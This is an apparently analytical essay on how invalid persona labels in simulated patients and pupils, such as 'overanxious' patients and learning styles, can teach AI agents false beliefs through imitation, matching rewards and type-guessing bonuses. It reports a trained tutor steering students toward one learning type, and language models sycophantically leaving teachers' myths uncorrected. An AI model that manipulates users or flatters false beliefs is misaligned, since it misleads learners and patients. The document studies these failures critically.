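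In the DSM-5 field trials, kappa for major depression was only 0.28, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. If clinicians diagnose 30% of a clinic's patients with depression, a kappa of 0.28 means that a patient who gets this diagnosis from one clinician has about a 50% chance of getting it from a second. With a kappa of 0.70, the chance would be 79%.

This comparison puts depression at a slight disadvantage because the PTSD study used a structured interview designed for that disorder, whereas the field trials focused on whether the new diagnoses were practical and useful in clinics. Still, 0.28 is low for such a common diagnosis, and it affects how developers should score agents. An agent that misses depression in a simulated patient is wrong because the diagnosis is written into the persona, but a second psychiatrist might agree with the agent about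 a real patient.

### Overlapping disorders and the alternative

Low agreement is one of several problems with diagnostic categories. *The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program* also lists pervasive comorbidity (having more than one disorder at once), large differences between people with the same diagnosis, and symptoms not specific to one disorder. For example, three of the six symptoms that DSM-5 lists for generalized anxiety disorder (tiredness, poor concentration and poor sleep) are also on its list for depression.

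The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) groups symptoms that tend to occur together and replaces categories with dimensions that run from normal to abnormal. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* describes more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, which combine into six broad spectra and, at the top, a general factor common to all mental disorders. Each person has a profile of severities instead of a diagnosis that is simply "present" or "absent", as *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* puts it. A persona's profile might be "severe insomnia, moderately low mood, no suspiciousness", which gives a simulator much more detail than "depressed" does.

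HiTOP also has problems. *Construct and criterion validity of the HiTOP spectra* compared 257 people who had disorders involving distressing bodily symptoms with 1,007 healthy people. Seven measures of temperament distinguished the groups better than the five maladaptive traits that represented HiTOP's spectra. Borsboom's objection to the Big Five applies to HiTOP as well, since finding that symptoms occur together doesn't show what causes them.

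Diagnostic categories are also worth keeping for practical reasons. A family doctor can tell a psychiatrist a lot with the words "bipolar disorder". Most treatment trials recruit patients by diagnosis, so the evidence on what works is organized by diagnosis too, and many insurers won't pay for care without one. It makes sense for a simulated patient's record to include a diagnosis, as long as the persona also lists that patient's own symptoms.

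### How laypeople explain disorder

Folk diagnoses often judge a person as well as describe them. *Dimensions of Folk Psychiatry* (Haslam) proposes four ways in which laypeople think about mental disorder. They may judge that a behavior is abnormal (pathologizing), hold the person responsible for it (moralizing), or attribute it to the body (medicalizing) or to a psychological fault (psychologizing). *Lay conceptions of mental disorder* (Haslam, Ban and Kaufmann, 2007) applies the same model to other kinds of psychological deviance, so the model covers judgments of character as well as illness.

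"The Dramatizer" is largely a moralizing label, because it implies that patients exaggerate to get attention. "Overanxious", a common label in simulated patients, pathologizes worry. It implies that the patient worries more than is normal, without specifying how much worry would be normal for someone who might be having a heart attack.

Haslam has also argued that concepts related to harm, such as trauma, bullying and mental disorder, have widened over recent decades to include milder cases and new kinds of case. He calls this "concept creep". A language model has presumably learned both the older and the wider meanings, so if a persona description includes "has trauma", the model could simulate a survivor of torture or someone who once had a harsh boss.

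### Patients built from beliefs and expert advice

Two systems from 2024 relied on clinicians for details that a clinical label leaves out. *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) simulates patients for trainees in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which tries to change the thoughts and beliefs that keep people distressed. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 "cognitive models", each linking a person's history and core beliefs, such as being unlovable, to thoughts, emotions and behavior in a particular situation. The psychologists drew on summaries of therapy transcripts but invented the cases. GPT-4 played each patient in one of six conversational styles, such as "reserved" or "pleasing". After the session, the trainee tried to reconstruct the patient's cognitive model and compared the reconstruction with the original.

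Twenty practitioners found these patients more realistic than GPT-4 working from a general description of depression or anxiety, with an average preference of 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2. One said talking to plain GPT-4 was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". Two LLM judges rated plain GPT-4 as more realistic, which is a good reason not to let a language model approve simulated patients by itself. The 13 trainees felt their skills had improved, but the study didn't test those skills. The feedback also relies on the assumption that CBT has correctly identified what drives each patient's distress.

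In *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), 25 counseling experts recreated difficult cases from memory. When an expert criticized a simulated patient's reply, an LLM turned the criticism into a rule, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation. The experts created 123 rules and rated the resulting patients as more authentic than patients based only on a written scenario. The scenario-only patients were too articulate and cooperative, even when described as "reluctant". Rules like these are fairly easy to audit because they describe behavior and seldom need a psychological construct to explain it.

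Later research found that both systems still overdo some signs of depression. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) ran them with seven LLMs and compared the results with depression-related conversations between people. Language typical of depression, such as "always" and "never", appeared in more of the simulated patients' messages. It was less frequent per word, however, because those messages averaged 64 to 319 words, compared with 18 for the humans. The simulated patients also improved too quickly. They began to leave the "problem" stage, in which people are stuck repeating the same story, by about the third turn, whereas more than 40% of the humans were still in it throughout the first 16 turns.

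The people in those conversations were actors or paid volunteers, so the study doesn't show exactly how much the simulations differ from real therapy. But experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) similarly found a simulated client too agreeable and polished. A counseling agent trained on such patients might overestimate how much a few kind words help.

### Patients with every symptom

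*The Average Patient* (2026) directly tests whether language models overstate textbook symptoms. The researchers gave each of 17 models a one-line persona with a stated severity of depression, then had it complete the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks people to rate nine symptoms from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day").

| Severity in the persona | PHQ-9 range for that severity | Models' median total |
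|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

Only the severe patients had a typical total in the right range. The wording may partly explain the errors, because "mild depression" can also be a diagnosis, and the usual threshold for that diagnosis is a total of 10. But when the researchers said only that daily life was mildly affected, the two models they tested still exceeded the mild range in at least 94% of responses.

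The models' simulated patients also exaggerated the typical picture of an illness and left out much of the variation among real patients. Among those with total scores from 15 to 24, the simulated patients reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 99% of responses, compared with 47% to 62% for comparable real people. They were less likely to report unusual symptoms. On a questionnaire about bodily complaints, they reported fainting 21% of the time, compared with 76% for real people with the same totals.

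More detailed personas don't fully solve this. *TalkDep* (2025) describes 12 simulated patients with depression, whose personas state how severe each key symptom is. Two clinical psychologists who had not helped design the patients rated them 3.92 out of 5 on average for realism and related qualities. Yet in interviews reported in *The Average Patient*, 81% to 100% of the TalkDep patients labeled moderate or worse seemed to have all eight symptoms, compared with 45% to 80% of real people with the same total scores. A psychologist who rates one patient at a time could easily miss this difference, because some real patients do have every symptom. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) adds that a persona based on formal criteria may mention the expected symptoms but miss the thoughts, feelings and relationships that characterize a disorder.

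Uniform patients also make poor tests. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a patient simulator as part of the measuring instrument, because its answers determine what evidence an interviewer can find. In *The Average Patient*, simulated patients given a real person's symptom profile lacked, on average, about 19% of the eight symptoms. An assessment agent correctly judged 96% to 98% of symptoms as present or absent, while an agent that always answered "present" would have scored 81%. Patients given only a severity label had almost all the symptoms, so always answering "present" would have scored as well as the assessment agent.

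The real profiles also restored half to two thirds of the variation between patients. They came from a public health survey, so a developer can get similar data without access to medical records.

### Patients told to exaggerate

The exaggeration in those studies was unintended, but other systems prompt the model to exaggerate. In *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) based simulated emergency patients on 170 real hospital records of patients with one of five conditions: heart attack, stroke, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection or a blocked intestine. The researchers found the Big Five too broad for medical conversations and instead wrote six personalities with advice from medical experts. The instructions for the "overanxious" personality include "Provide detailed, dramatic descriptions of minor discomforts, framing them as severe" and a reminder that the patient "tends to exaggerate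 symptoms".

The paper's own illustration shows the problem with this label. It assigns the overanxious personality to a 77-year-old woman who is short of breath and whose record rates her pain 10 out of 10. Her discomfort isn't minor, and she can't overstate it on a scale where it is already at the maximum.

Four clinicians talked with PatientSim's simulated patients and gave them an average rating of 3.89 out of 4. They rated, among other things, how consistently each patient showed the assigned personality and whether it communicated as they would expect a real emergency patient to. These ratings can't show that patients who sound anxious overstate their symptoms, because clinicians who wrongly believe this would find a simulated patient who fits the belief realistic.

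The label has spread to other systems. *MoBayes* (2026), which presents a clinical decision support system, took its personas from PatientSim and defines the overanxious one as a patient who "over-reports". *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can explain hospital discharge instructions. Its "anxious" patient takes a headache for a possible aneurysm, while a "minimizer" calls sharp pain "a little soreness". Two emergency physicians checked 48 of the 320 patients.

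Jang and colleagues tested eight agents, and with all of them, anxious and distrustful simulated patients understood less than others. This may be weak evidence about the agents' teaching, because the simulated patients still had their personality instructions when they answered the comprehension questions. A language model told to keep worrying may give worse answers however clearly an agent explains the plan.

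*EmoPatient* (2026), a system for practicing conversations about terminal illness, separates personality from the medical facts. Its optional "verbose" and "distrustful" personalities change how a patient talks but not the clinical profile. PatientSim also stores the facts separately, but its overanxious patient is told to misreport them.

Some agents may already train with doubtful personality labels. *ProMed* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to teach medical models to ask better questions, describes a patient simulator with random Myers-Briggs profiles. Its default simulator has no personality profile and answers directly from the medical facts, so an auditor would have to check which simulator a given model trained with.

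### What an agent could learn to discount

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agent practices on 1,200 simulated emergency patients, of whom one in five is seriously ill. One in six of the seriously ill and one in six of the rest are overanxious and always call the pain "unbearable". Among the other 1,000 patients, 80% of the seriously ill and 10% of the rest use that word.

| | Seriously ill and says "unbearable" | Not seriously ill and says "unbearable" | Chance that "unbearable" means serious illness |
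|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Overanxious patients | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Everyone | 200 | 240 | 45% |

If the agent can't tell which patients are overanxious, it will learn to take "unbearable" less seriously from everybody, since 45% of the patients who say it are now seriously ill, instead of 67%. If it can recognize an anxious manner, the effect on anxious patients is worse. Only 20% of the simulated anxious patients who say "unbearable" are seriously ill, the same share as among all patients, so the word gives the agent no information. Suppose frightened people at a real hospital describe pain as accurately as anyone else. When a frightened man there says "unbearable," he has a 67% chance of being seriously ill, but the agent will estimate 20%.

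This is an inference, because none of these studies trained an agent on simulated patients who overstate pain and then tested it on real patients. The result would also depend on the cases and the reward. Every PatientSim record belongs to someone with one of the five conditions, so an agent rewarded for correct diagnoses would lose points if it dismissed the overanxious patients. It might even learn to disregard their manner, which would be useful. The risk is greater if a library mostly gives trivial complaints to patients who exaggerate, or if the reward penalizes unnecessary tests.

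The error could be serious because doctors depend heavily on what patients tell them. Kyung and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 80% of diagnoses rely on the patient's history alone. An agent that communicates only by text has even less information, since it can't see that a patient is pale or sweating. Dismissing an anxious patient may mean missing a heart attack, which is far worse than the heart test of a few minutes that may result from taking the patient too seriously.

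An agent trained on simulated exaggeration might not recognize real exaggeration. *The Average Patient* uses data from a study in which 39 uninjured students were told to fake an injury for money and then completed a questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms. Their totals were no higher than those of injured students, and they answered "not at all" almost as often. Of the 17 language models given the same instruction, 15 had higher totals and chose "extremely" more often than when they played a genuine patient. The student groups were small, and faking an injury isn't the same as overstating real pain. But if the pattern holds, an agent trained on the models' responses would treat extreme answers as a sign of exaggeration, so it would suspect patients in extreme pain and believe most of the fakers.

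## How an invalid label changes what the agent learns

An invalid label in a persona harms an agent only if something in training passes on the false belief behind it. The agent may copy dialogues whose author had the label in mind. It may practice with simulated users who do better when it treats them according to their label, or get higher scores from an LLM judge for treating them that way. The developer may also reward it directly for working out which label a user has. All of these features appear in published systems, although their effect on real users is mostly inferred.

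### Copying dialogues written around a label

PACE, the mathematics tutor mentioned earlier, learned by imitation. In *One Size doesn't Fit All*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted it to adapt to each pupil's learning style. They wrote profiles of six children, inspired by the main characters of the school television series *Recess*, and took grade-school mathematics problems from a public collection. GPT-4 played both the pupil and the tutor.

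The pupil's profile covers things like gender, interests, character and experiences, but not learning style. Before the lesson, GPT-4 reads the profile as the tutor and infers whether the child is sensing or intuitive, active or reflective, and sequential or global. Liu and colleagues drop Felder and Silverman's visual scale because the lessons are text chats. GPT-4 then writes a strategy to suit that style, such as using physical objects with a sensing child or looking for patterns with an intuitive one. During the lesson, it asks guiding questions instead of giving answers.

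An auditor who read only the pupils' profiles would therefore miss the learning styles. GPT-4's inference of those styles is also doubtful, because it can be based partly on gender and because the pupils, at about ten, are below the age range of Felder's questionnaire.

Liu and colleagues discarded dialogues of five turns or fewer, those in which the pupil's problem remained unresolved, and others they judged to be poor, which left 1,410. They used 1,200 of these to fine-tune LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, to reproduce the tutor's lines.

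Discarding the failures is a reasonable way to collect good examples, but it hides how often each strategy failed. If physical objects had helped in only 40 of 100 lessons with sensing children, the training data could include the 40 successes but none of the 60 failures. A model trained on this data could not distinguish a strategy that usually works from one that rarely does.

To see whether the learning-style step helped, Liu and colleagues compared the trained tutor's replies with GPT-4's replies in dialogues they had kept out of training. They averaged nine measures of how similar the texts were:

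| Tutor | Average similarity to GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B before training | 24.13 |
| PACE without the style and strategy step | 32.65 |
| PACE without the guiding-question method | 33.33 |
| PACE | 34.55 |

The PACE paper reasons circularly when it takes the drop from 34.55 to 32.65 as evidence that a tutor should consider learning styles. GPT-4 wrote the reference replies after inferring a style and choosing a strategy to suit it, so a tutor without that step lacks something that shaped the replies it is scored against. If GPT-4 had inferred each child's star sign and taught accordingly, removing the star-sign step would probably have lowered the score too. The drop is also fairly small, since the tutor without the step kept 8.52 of the 10.42 points that PACE gained over the untrained model.

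GPT-4 also ranked replies from PACE and several other models on six criteria, and PACE did best on all of them. But "personalization" included how well the replies took account of the pupil's learning styles, and "consistency" included whether they aligned with those styles. PACE also did well with new pupils whose personas differed from the original six, but GPT-4 again played the pupils and did the judging. No human learner took part, so the study can't show whether a child would learn more from PACE.

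A forerunner of PACE taught real people. In *Empowering Personalized Learning through a Conversation-based Tutoring System with Student Modeling*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 20 participants for their learning styles on the same three scales and gave the answers to a GPT-4 tutor of English writing. After the lessons, the participants' estimated chance of answering a question correctly was 7.5 percentage points lower for pronouns, 1.6 points higher for punctuation and 1.0 point lower for transitions. These results don't support matching teaching to learning styles, but they don't show that it failed either, because the study had no control group, the sessions were short, and the test questions did not closely follow the lessons.

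Park and colleagues' participants wrote 3.9 words per message on average, compared with 44.67 for PACE's simulated pupils. A tutor that has practiced on such talkative pupils will have much less information to use when it tries to adapt to a real one.

### Simulated users who do better when matched

A simulated user can make a matching rule true, at least inside the simulator. Dorça, Lima and colleagues, in *Simulação de Aprendizagem em Estudantes como Ferramenta para Minimização de Custos*, a Brazilian paper on testing educational software, do this with a formula. Each simulated student has a "real" preference on each of Felder's four scales, and the software chooses a style for each lesson. The student's score for the lesson is

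score = 100 − 20 × α × D

Here D is the number of scales (0 to 4) on which the lesson doesn't fit the student, plus a random amount of up to 1 if any unmet preference is strong or moderate. The multiplier α is a random number between 0 and 1.

Dorça and colleagues explain that α stands for the many other things that affect learning. But α only multiplies the mismatch, so a perfectly matched student always scores 100, even if the material is far too hard. One of their simulated students has two strong preferences, one moderate and one slight. If every random number is drawn uniformly from its range, this student averages 52.5 when the lesson matches none of the four, below the pass mark of 60.

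Dorça and colleagues used these students to test software that detects learning styles through reinforcement learning. The software guesses a student's style, teaches accordingly, and revises the guess based on the student's results. In the experiment they describe, the initial guess was wrong on all four scales, and the software had corrected all of them by the end. They conclude that this validated their approach.

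The experiment shows that the software can recover a rule its developers built into the simulated students. It can't show that real students follow that rule, and Dorça and colleagues point out that nobody could know a real student's true style exactly. They present this as a reason to use simulation, but it is also a reason to doubt what the software would be detecting in a real class.

*A Stochastic Approach for Automatic and Dynamic Modeling of Students' Learning Styles*, an earlier paper by Dorça, Lima and colleagues (2012), describes software that revises its record of a student's learning style when it detects learning difficulties. They cite research in which students did better when the teaching adapted to their style, and accept that other factors affect performance too. But if a real student fails because she never learned fractions, software of this kind may respond by changing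 her learning-style label.

A prompt can have much the same effect as a formula. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses Google's Gemini to write conversations between a teacher and a student who likes discussions, lectures, hands-on activities or stories. The prompt also specifies how the student reacts to other kinds of teaching. In four of the six possible reactions, the student becomes rude, disengaged, frustrated or anxious, and the student might adapt in only one.

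In one sample conversation, a student who likes discussions gets a lecture on the periodic table and says, "I don't think I can learn this way." In another, the teacher agrees to try a discussion, and the student soon understands the topic. But in a third, a student who asks for stories or games in a lesson on foreshadowing gets neither and still begins to understand it.

Shani and colleagues used these conversations to fine-tune two smaller models, one to play the student and one as the first version of the teacher. The teacher could therefore learn a matching rule twice, first by copying Gemini's teachers and then by practicing with the student model, which had learned to react badly to a mismatch.

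### Judges that look for matching

An LLM judge can reward a teacher for matching a student's preferences whether or not the student learns anything. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) present CURIO, a method for training agents to find out about their users and adapt to them. They tested it in Shani and colleagues' simulated classroom and had Gemini judge which of two teachers adapted better. They told Gemini that a teacher should avoid hands-on activities if the student prefers storytelling, and avoid storytelling if the student prefers hands-on activities.

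This is a strict matching rule. A teacher who followed Felder's advice to mix methods would do badly under it.

In both PACE and CURIO, these judges compared finished agents and did not supply the reward during training. But developers could easily reuse the same instructions to supply the reward in a later round of training. The teacher would then learn to withhold stories from some students and experiments from others, even if both methods helped every student.

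The judge behind Shani and colleagues' training reward had to prefer clear, enthusiastic teaching in which students take part and feel comfortable, and to look beyond whether the student understood the topic. Its instructions didn't mention learning styles, but it could still indirectly favor teaching matched to a student's supposed style, because a simulated student who becomes anxious or rude after a mismatch won't seem very comfortable. An auditor who searched the instructions for "learning style" would miss this problem.

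### A reward for guessing the user's type

CURIO's main innovation is a bonus for learning about the user. After each exchange, a separate language model reads the conversation and estimates how likely the student is to be each type. In the simplest version, the teacher's bonus is the increase in the probability of the correct type:

bonus = probability after the exchange − probability before it

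Wan and colleagues multiply the increase in the model's probability for the student's correct type by 9 and add the result to the ordinary reward for the quality of the conversation. With two types, a model without any information about the student would start at 0.5. If the teacher asks how the student likes to learn, and the answer raises the probability of the correct type to 0.9, the bonus is 9 × 0.4 = 3.6.

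The student types are learning styles, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. One passage pairs hands-on activities with lectures, while the judge's instructions and the results pair them with storytelling. A teacher can reasonably ask about such preferences. The problem is that every simulated student must be one of two fixed types, and the judge then treats the type as a reason to avoid the other method.

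As intended, the bonus taught the teacher to ask about the student's preference in its first message. The judge found this teacher better adapted than one trained without the bonus in 75% of comparisons, but worse in general quality in 60%. A teacher trained with a version of the bonus based on the logarithm of the probability won on both measures.

Wan and colleagues defend the bonus by citing a theorem showing that rewards of this form don't change which behavior is best overall, and only make it easier to find. If that holds for the bonus, a teacher would have no lasting reason to identify a type that made no difference to the main reward.

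But the bonuses in a conversation add up to the final probability minus the starting one, because the intermediate probabilities cancel out. A teacher that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 3.6 more than one that never asks, even if the difference doesn't help the student learn. To keep the theorem's guarantee in a short conversation, the developer would have to cancel that final amount, but the formula has no term for this.

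In another version, Wan and colleagues gave the teacher a bonus for the estimating model's certainty, whether or not the estimate was right. The teacher then began to push students towards one type. In one conversation, a student loves stories and games, but the teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and suggests experiments. The student then agrees that doing things is the best way to learn. Against the teacher with no bonus, this version won 96% of comparisons with hands-on students and 0.5% with storytelling students.

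Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and conclude that the bonus should depend on the correct type. This is a good solution in a simulator, where the developer knows each student's type. It doesn't help if real students don't fall into the types, because an agent trained to sort everyone into two groups may still try to sort them. Real children may also be as willing as the simulated student to agree with a confident teacher.

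The paper's other task mixes sensible rules with doubtful ones. A fitness adviser chooses among eight recommendations after learning about a customer's age, injuries, finances, personality, motivation, and liking for the outdoors. Asking about injuries is clearly sensible, but the rules also assign team sports to healthy outdoor extraverts and jogging or hiking to healthy outdoor introverts, and they treat everyone aged 55 or over as injured. Wan and colleagues report results only for a scripted adviser on this task. An adviser trained with the bonus could learn to ask about extraversion as carefully as about injuries, because both help identify the "correct" recommendation.

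### When matching wins in simulation

A false matching rule can make a worse tutor look better, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tutor can use a visual method, V, or an auditory method, A. In reality, V gives every student a 0.50 chance of solving the next problem, and A gives every student a 0.40 chance. Half the simulated students are labeled "visual" and half "auditory", and the simulator adds 0.15 to the chance of success whenever the method matches the label.

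| Students | Chance of success with V | Chance of success with A |
|---|---|---|
| Real students, whatever their label | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Simulated "visual" students | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Simulated "auditory" students | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The simulated students show a crossover interaction that good experiments with real learners have not found. In the simulator, always using V gives an average of (0.65 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.575, while matching the method to the label gives (0.65 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.60. With real students, matching lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.45 because it gives half of them the weaker method.

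| Tutor | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses V | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Matches the method to the label | **0.60** | 0.45 |

If the reward is the chance of success, training will favor the matching tutor. More training won't correct the mistake, because that tutor already earns the most reward. Adding more simulated students won't help either if they all follow the same rule.

The general condition is simple. Both tutors use V with "visual" students, so only the "auditory" students make a difference. Matching gives them a method that is truly worse by some amount, *d*, but adds the false bonus, *b*. Matching therefore wins in simulation whenever

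*b* > *d*

that is, whenever the false bonus exceeds the true difference between the methods. Here *b* is 0.15 and *d* is 0.10. If the visual method were better by 0.20 instead, the tutor would learn to use it with everyone, and the false rule would do no damage.

The condition also limits the harm. Matching can score higher in the simulator only if *d* is smaller than *b*, so a student who gets the wrong method loses less than the false bonus. A simulator that slightly exaggerates the benefit of matching can lead the tutor to choose a slightly worse method, but not a much worse one. If the two methods are equally good, matching does not lower test scores, though the tutor may still waste time finding out the label.

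Small errors can add up, however. A simulated student can widen the gap between match and mismatch either by doing better after a match or by getting anxious after a mismatch. A judge that gives extra credit for matching widens it further. If the simulator and the judge each add 0.06, neither error alone outweighs a true difference of 0.10, but together they do. An auditor who checked them separately might approve both.

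So far the tutor has known every student's label. Suppose that it has to guess, and is right with probability *c* for both kinds of student. Wrong guesses lose the bonus, so matching now wins only if

*b* × (2*c* − 1) > *d*

With the numbers above, matching beats always using V in the simulator only if the tutor guesses the type correctly more than five times out of six. If it is right 75% of the time, matching averages 0.5625, and always using V is still better. If a reward for guessing the type raised the tutor's accuracy to 90%, matching would average 0.585 and become the better choice. Such a reward can therefore do harm even if it doesn't refer to teaching methods.

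The condition doesn't apply to pure imitation. A model like PACE copies the tutor in its examples. If that tutor always matches, the model will learn to match even where the other method is far better, because nothing in its training compares the two.

The model depends on two assumptions, that training finds the behavior with the highest reward and that real students give the agent the same cues as the simulated ones. If real students never mention a learning style, the trained tutor might default to V. The arithmetic can't show whether an agent's habit persists outside the simulator, so that has to be tested.

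### Whether labels only add variety

A developer might reply that the labels don't have to be valid, because they make simulated users differ from one another, and an agent that has practiced with many kinds of user should cope better with real ones. Qiu and Gill (2026) offer a version of this argument in *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*. Their six simulated students, such as a "low-confidence novice" and an "easily frustrated beginner", have scores from 0 to 1 for prior knowledge, confidence, persistence, frustration and help-seeking. Qiu and Gill want enough variety that no teaching move is best for everyone, and don't claim that these profiles are psychologically realistic.

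This is a good argument for Qiu and Gill's purpose. They study four tutoring agents that propose different replies to the same student and then vote on which to send. Under all four voting rules they tried, the proposal that led before the agents discussed and revised their ideas lost the final vote in more than half of the turns. This finding is about how the tutors reach a decision, so it doesn't depend much on whether any real student resembles the personas. They also did not train the tutors on the results.

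If no teaching move is best for everyone, different students must do best with different moves, which is a crossover interaction. The full persona descriptions include some rules for which moves suit which students. The low-confidence novice "benefits from explicit reassurance and step-by-step scaffolding", and the overconfident student responds best to diagnostic questions and counterexamples. These rules may well be right, but the paper gives no evidence for them, and the simulated student receives them as part of its instructions.

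The help-avoidant student also shows how loosely defined such labels can be. This student's confidence score is 0.7 in the paper's summary table but 0.3 in the full description, which also calls the student insecure. A tutor might reasonably treat a confident student who doesn't want help differently from a frightened one who doesn't dare to ask.

Qiu and Gill report that the simulated students improved in most conditions, but treat these results as descriptive. That caution is right, since some of the improvement may come from the simulated students following their descriptions. If a developer used the same personas to train a tutor to maximize the students' scores, the descriptions would help determine which teaching was rewarded.

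The variety argument works for training when no reward depends on matching the teaching method to the label. Suppose the labels in the numerical model affect only what students ask for. "Visual" students request pictures and "auditory" students request spoken explanations, but each method works equally well for both groups. Always using V then averages 0.50 in the simulator and matching averages 0.45, as in reality. The tutor will learn to use V with everyone, and may also learn that a student's request is a poor guide to what will help. The labels are worth keeping here because a tutor trained without self-described auditory learners might handle the first one badly.

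The label can also affect what the agent learns in other ways, so the judge must not give credit for matching the label, the developer must not reward guesses about it, and the example dialogues must not come from a tutor that used it.

Wan and colleagues' comparison teacher gives the argument some support. It trained with the same labeled students, but its reward had no term for learning styles, and it adapted to those styles less than the teachers that got a bonus for guessing them correctly. Wan and colleagues also say that optimizing the reward without the bonus hurts personalization. The labels alone were evidently not enough to teach it a strong matching rule, even with students who could become anxious or rude.

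Developers can't count on this, because a language model may add the false bonus without being told to. In the prisoner's dilemma games described earlier, agents that received only a Myers-Briggs label still acted out the stereotype. A model trained on thousands of web pages about visual learners may likewise make a "visual" pupil understand diagrams unusually well, even if the developer has deleted every sentence about how to teach such pupils.

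An auditor can check for a false bonus before training starts. The tutor teaches the same lessons with each method to simulated students with each label, and the auditor compares the average rewards, including any points from the judge. In the numerical model, V earns 0.25 more than A with "visual" students and 0.05 less with "auditory" ones. The false bonus is half the difference between these two results, or (0.25 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.15. The check is also worth running on a simulator trained on records of real students, since a label in its prompt can still introduce the stereotype. A result close to zero would support the claim that the label only adds variety. If the result is clearly above zero, the simulator contains a matching rule, even if the developer didn't intend one.

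## Testing whether a trained agent acts on the label

The check for a false bonus examines the simulator before training starts. After training, an auditor can examine the agent. Asking it whether people learn better when teaching matches their learning style is not enough, because a tutor may answer "no" and still give a diagram to every pupil who claims to be a visual learner.

Language models can be this inconsistent even about physics. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it.

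Reinforcement learning may widen this gap, because it rewards what a tutor does with pupils and may never change how the tutor answers questions about learning styles.

### The same myth as a statement and as an assumption

In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 on 20 "neuromyths", or popular misconceptions about the brain and learning. These include the matching rule for learning styles and the false claims that people use only 10% of their brains and that left-brained and right-brained pupils learn differently.

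The researchers presented each myth in four ways. The first was a statement that the model had to call correct or incorrect. The second was a teacher's question, written with the help of working teachers, that assumed the myth was true. In the learning-styles question, for example, a teacher asks for ideas to raise the achievement of "my visual learners". The other two added an instruction to the teacher's question, either to rely on scientific evidence or to correct unsupported assumptions. In all three question versions, the researchers counted a reply as an error if it didn't point out the misconception.

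| Version | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Teacher's question | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| Teacher's question, with a request for evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| Teacher's question, with a request to correct assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

The models did better on bare statements than teachers, who accept 40% to 60% of such myths in most earlier surveys. But when replying to teachers' questions, the models left the myth uncorrected more than half the time. Asking for scientific evidence made little difference, except with Gemini. Asking for corrections reduced the error rate to slightly below that for bare statements, so the models evidently could recognize the myths but mostly didn't correct them unless asked. Richter and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems to believe.

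The same pattern appeared with 16 true statements about the brain. The models wrongly rejected only 6% to 17% of these, but when a teacher's question assumed the opposite, the models missed the mistake 58% to 70% of the time.

The paper reports 4,136 analyzed responses to the myths, but its described design (20 myths, four versions, three models and 14 runs) would produce 3,360. The discrepancy matters little given the differences of 25 to 41 points between bare statements and teachers' questions. It is a more serious limit that all the responses concern the same 20 myths, so the study is weaker evidence about other myths than the number of responses suggests. The rates are also averages across myths, so the rate for learning styles may be higher or lower.

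It is unclear which instruction reduced the errors. One example in the paper adds only the request to correct assumptions, but elsewhere the paper combines it with the request for evidence. *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* (Moeller and Spitzer, 2025), a summary by two of the researchers, also combines the two requests.

These were general-purpose models from early 2025, and none had been trained on personas for the study. There seems to be no replication on 2026 models, which may well do better. Still, the results show that an ordinary model can accept a myth in half of its replies before any persona training, so an auditor can learn little from a trained agent's score without a score for the model it started from.

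In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested 50 beliefs from popular psychology, such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. With neutral wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. They compared these rates with human rates of 63% and 51%. The scoring treats all 50 beliefs as false, including "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people", so some of the answers scored as errors are defensible.

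The models did much worse when the prompt included misleading text. Koopman and Zuccon had a language model write a short passage in favor of each myth, then gave the models that passage along with the question. Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, though Llama 4 accepted only 4%. A paragraph about learning styles in a tutor's instructions, or in a pupil profile that the tutor reads, might have a similar effect. An auditor should test the agent with the instructions it will have in use, and then without them.

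### Tutors under pressure

A pupil may also defend the label. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in six school and college subjects. In each conversation, a scripted pupil states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the pupil pushes back. The pupil may cite class notes, plead not to be told the answer is wrong, or use advanced jargon that doesn't apply.

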